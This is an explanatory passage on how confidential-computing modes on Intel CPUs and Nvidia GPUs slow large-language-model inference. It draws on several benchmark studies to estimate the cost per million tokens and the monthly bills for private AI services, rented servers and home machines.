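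The largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, needed the memory of two processors. Using two raised TDX's performance overhead to between 12 and 24 per cent and SGX's to as much as 230 per cent, partly because the software put data in memory attached to the wrong processor. In this setup, the model generated text more slowly than most people read.

The team also rented an Nvidia H100 from Microsoft's cloud. Confidential mode reduced its throughput on the 7-billion-parameter model by 4.4 to 7.5 per cent, with smaller reductions when prompts were longer and more requests ran together. Intel helped fund the study and supplied hardware, but the worst results were for Intel's own products, so there is little sign that this biased the findings.

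For small jobs, a token from a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much as one from a confidential CPU at Google's spot prices, which are discounted rates for spare capacity. The costs were equal at about 128 simultaneous requests. This difference matters little to most individuals, because a 7-billion-parameter model also runs on a laptop.

### Tests on newer and larger machines

*OpenPcc* tries to measure the slowdown from its own privacy checks separately from that of the hardware's encryption. The baseline was the same gateway and model server with the protections off. Turning them all on increased the median wait for the first token by 6.73 per cent and reduced the median writing speed by 3.78 per cent. Both figures include the effect of the hardware's encryption. OpenPcc's own work of producing and checking attestations adds about 12 milliseconds per request if 200 requests share one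 attestation, which is too short a delay for anyone to notice.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found larger penalties in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, which tested a single H100 in Google's cloud. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model and 17.5 per cent with a 30-billion-parameter one, so each token cost 17.7 and 21.1 per cent more. The paper calls the larger figures drops in throughput, but they show how much faster the GPU ran without confidential mode.

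*EnclaveX* reports an even higher throughput overhead on an H200, 62.8 per cent with one request at a time and 35 per cent with 64 at once. Its tests used an early-2025 version of Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software. Nvidia has since adapted that software to confidential mode, which may explain much of the difference from later results.

### When the penalty grows

The slowdown depends mainly on how often the main processor communicates with the GPU, because the GPU calculates at almost its normal speed. A model writes in steps, and each step adds one token to every conversation in progress. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a single command to a B200 GPU took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. In one test, the model server vLLM sent about 185 commands per step. The added delay lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds and cut the rate of output by a third.

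The extra 2.3 milliseconds stay the same when more people use the machine, but each step takes longer. They would add only 10 per cent to a 23-millisecond step. A person alone on a confidential server therefore has the largest percentage slowdown.

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured the slowdown from confidential mode on eight B300 GPUs running the large model Kimi K2.6. For a single request with a short prompt, confidential mode increased the time per token by 118 per cent. With 32 longer requests at once, the increase was 49 per cent. These runs used vLLM without changes for confidential mode. Software that Nvidia had adapted reduced the slowdown to about 1 per cent in the best case.

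Several other choices make the penalty worse:

- **Splitting a model across more GPUs** adds exchanges between them, each with its own small delay.
- **Speculative decoding**, a shortcut that guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them, roughly tripled the penalty on one GPU to about 70 per cent.
- **Short answers** leave less writing time over which to spread the cost of reading the prompt. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4 per cent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 per cent for answers of 2,048.

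Confidential computing can slow a faster GPU by a larger percentage. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that the same software lost about 10 per cent of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26 per cent on the much faster B300. The B300 finishes its calculations sooner, but encrypted transfers to it take about as long, so they account for a larger share of the total time. The B300 still produced at least one and a half times as many tokens in confidential mode as the RTX Pro 6000, so it remains the better machine for a busy service.

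Much of the loss comes from software designed to run several transfers at once, which confidential mode prevents. Yin and Wang changed one vLLM setting to turn off these simultaneous transfers, and output on the B300 rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode.

| Test | GPUs | Reported penalty | Conditions for the worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 4.4–7.5% less throughput | Few requests and short prompts |
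| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 17.7–21.1% higher cost per token | The larger model |
| *EnclaveX* | One H200 | 35–62.8% throughput overhead | One request at a time |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | 1.1–27.6% less throughput in the main tests, but up to 2.4 times slower with another model | One request at a time, with speculative decoding |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | 49–118% more time per token | One request, unadapted software |
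| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | About 3% less throughput for long answers | Short answers, at 14.4% |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance. The best results support this, but a service that installs standard software without tuning it should expect less. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil. Both companies would benefit from showing a small performance loss, which makes their unfavourable results more believable. Yin and Wang's headline results come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

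### The price of suitable hardware

Confidential mode also limits which chips a provider can buy. Chrapek and colleagues noted in 2025 that the mode excluded older GPUs such as the A100, which companies use to save money. They put the price of their H100 at about $30,000, excluding the server. Nvidia now offers confidential mode on the RTX Pro 6000 too, which gives smaller services another option.

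Someone who runs a model at home doesn't need confidential hardware, because they own the machine, but it must have a lot of memory. Dragos lists a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI, at $6,950.

Memory has become expensive. In October 2026 Nvidia released a DGX Spark with 64 gigabytes of memory, half the usual amount, starting at $4,999 (Kampman, 2026, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*). Nvidia has struggled to keep the machine near its launch price, according to *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026). At the usual compression of half a byte per parameter, 64 gigabytes can hold a model of roughly 100 billion parameters and leave some room for the operating system and the conversation.

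Providers face the same problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* that Nvidia's largest customers have learned its AI servers will cost over 15 per cent more from early 2027 because of memory prices. Users will probably pay more as a result, through higher rents and API prices, whether or not they use an enclave.

### The cost of a million tokens

A short formula combines the slowdown and the rent:

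cost per million tokens = hourly machine price × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

The speeds come from tests by Asad and Grunseid, who ran MiniMax-M2.7, an open-weight model with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200 GPUs. Each request had a prompt of 1,024 tokens and an answer of 2,048. In confidential mode, the server generated 176.7 tokens per second for a single request and 5,717.2 across 128 simultaneous requests.

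Rents vary by supplier and contract. This estimate assumes $5 an hour per GPU, or $40 an hour for the eight-GPU server. At 176.7 tokens per second, the cost for one user is 40 × 1,000,000 ÷ (176.7 × 3,600), or $62.88 per million tokens. For 128 users, it is $1.94 per million tokens. Both costs change in proportion to the rent.

| | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | $64.34 | $62.88 |
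| 128 requests at a time | $1.84 | $1.94 |

Sharing the server cuts the cost of each token by a factor of 32, and encryption adds less than 6 per cent to that lower cost. The lone user's confidential tokens look slightly cheaper than normal ones only because results varied by about two percentage points between runs. Even if poor software doubled the cost on the shared server, a token would cost about a seventeenth of what the lone user pays.

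The price of memory could also affect the cost more than encryption does. If a 15 per cent rise in server prices were fully passed on, it would add 29 cents to the $1.94 rent, compared with 10 cents for encryption.

Sharing a server slows the response each user gets. With 128 people on the server, each receives about 45 tokens per second instead of 177, but 45 is still several times faster than most people read. Providers can get more total output from each GPU by slowing individual users further. In a test of ordinary servers, SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* reports over 4,000 tokens per second from each GPU while each user received 18. At about 800 words a minute, that is still faster than most people read.

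The choice of model also makes a large difference. NVIDIA claims a cost of two cents per million tokens for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on B200s without confidential mode. It also reports a peak of 60,000 tokens per second per GPU. At $5 an hour, that speed works out to 2.3 cents per million tokens, which is consistent with the claimed cost. Both figures are for a fully loaded machine under ideal conditions, which few services can maintain all day.

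### Paying for an idle machine

The $62.88 figure for a lone user is also too low, because it is based on a server generating text continuously. If someone asks 20 questions a day, with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and answers of about 2,000, including any hidden reasoning, the model generates about 1.2 million tokens over 30 days. At 176.7 tokens per second, that takes less than two hours.

If the supplier charged only for those two hours, the bill would be about $75, but the person would have to start the server for each question and stop it straight afterwards. Renting it for an hour every day costs $1,200 a month, and leaving it on all month costs $28,800, or $24,000 per million tokens.

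A smaller machine is more realistic for one person. At half a byte per parameter, MiniMax-M2.7 needs about 115 gigabytes, so it should fit on a single B200, which has 183 gigabytes of memory. Renting one GPU for an hour a day at $5 an hour costs $150 a month, but the person then has to save the day's questions for that hour.

Starting the server also takes time. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model into a confidential B300 with vLLM's standard method, so a user could pay for nearly five minutes of waiting before each short daily session. Their improved loader took 8.4 seconds. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), a study of the older H100, also found that confidential mode slows switching between models.

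Companies that sell inference also have servers that sit idle for part of the day. If customers fill the shared server only a quarter of the time, the machine cost per million tokens rises from $1.94 to $7.77. A small private service may therefore charge more than a large ordinary one simply because it has fewer customers.

### Five monthly bills

The same 20 questions a day allow a comparison of the main options. The example needs some assumptions, since sellers set their own prices:

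- The subscription costs $20 a month and allows this much use.
- Both API sellers fill their servers half the time and charge twice what the machines cost them, which makes their prices four times the figures for 128 requests.
- The home machine costs $6,950 and lasts four years.

| Option | Calculation | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Attested subscription | Flat fee | $20 |
| Attested API | 1.2 million tokens at $7.77 per million | $9.33 |
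| Same model on an ordinary API | 1.2 million tokens at $7.36 per million | $8.83 |
| Rented confidential server with one GPU | 30 hours at $5 | $150 |
| Home machine | $6,950 ÷ 48, plus about $1 of electricity | $146 |

The enclave adds 50 cents to the API bill. The difference would be much larger if the attested service had fewer customers. If its servers were full only 10 per cent of the time, while the ordinary service's were still full 50 per cent of the time, its customer would pay about $47 a month. Almost all of the increase would cover the cost of idle machines.

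The API is cheaper than the subscription for anyone who asks fewer than about 43 such questions a day. But an API customer has to find or write an app that checks the attestation. A good subscription includes one, which for many people is worth the extra $11.

A dedicated server is hard to justify on cost. It has one privacy advantage, because a bug in the model server can't pass one customer's text to another when there is only one customer. But the person becomes responsible for the server's software, including its passwords and updates, and few individuals would manage that as well as a competent company.

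The home machine becomes cheaper than the attested API only at about 19 million tokens a month. The home model ran at 12.3 tokens per second on SvelteBench, and at that speed it would need 14 hours a day to generate that many. An AI agent that works through the night might use that much, but a person asking questions won't. A home model makes the most financial sense on a computer somebody already owns, since the only new expense is electricity.

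MiniMax-M2.7 would barely fit in the 128 gigabytes of the larger DGX Spark, and not in the smaller $4,999 version. A home user will often have to accept a smaller model. People who buy such a machine mainly for privacy are paying to keep their prompts out of data centres altogether, which no subscription offers.

### Costs that are not on the bill

**Confidential capacity is scarce.** In 2025 Chrapek and colleagues found confidential H100s in full service only at Microsoft and Google. OpenAI has said it is still acquiring capacity for its own private service. Scarcity can raise the price of confidential machines. A 20 per cent premium would raise the cost of a token by over three times as much as encryption does in the shared example.

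The available machines are also less flexible. Yin and Wang could divide a server of eight B300s only into groups of one, two, four or eight, so a customer who needs three GPUs has to rent four. Providers must also keep more machines in reserve. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the 30-billion-parameter model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 in normal mode. They recommend starting with 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity. A service with less may make its users wait at busy times or turn new customers away.

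**Audits and engineering are fixed costs**, so here too each customer's share falls as more people join. Suppose a yearly audit costs $100,000. With 1,000 customers, each would pay $8.33 a month, almost as much as the whole attested API bill above. With 100,000 customers, each would pay about eight cents a month. This helps explain why Meta can commission a thorough audit while smaller services depend on volunteers. A very cheap private service with few customers probably isn't paying for much outside review.

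Engineers also have to adapt the software and maintain those changes. Yin and Wang's best improvement for busy servers needed only about 30 lines of code, but they first tested and rejected several other explanations for the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid had to build and test some fixes themselves because the standard model servers did not yet include them. Finding the cause of a slowdown also takes longer without the usual tools for measuring GPU performance.

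**Users may lose features and time.** Venice's encrypted modes, for example, switch off web search and memory, so users may have to paste in web pages by hand. Open-weight models can also need more attempts at a difficult job than the best closed ones, and the time spent correcting an answer can outweigh its low price.

**Private inference also takes the user's time.** A careful customer has to find out whether the app checks attestations, who owns the data centre and how the service handled its last breach. They may also have to keep a recovery key safe. A home machine needs updates and occasional repairs. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, an hour of this work each month costs as much as the subscription.
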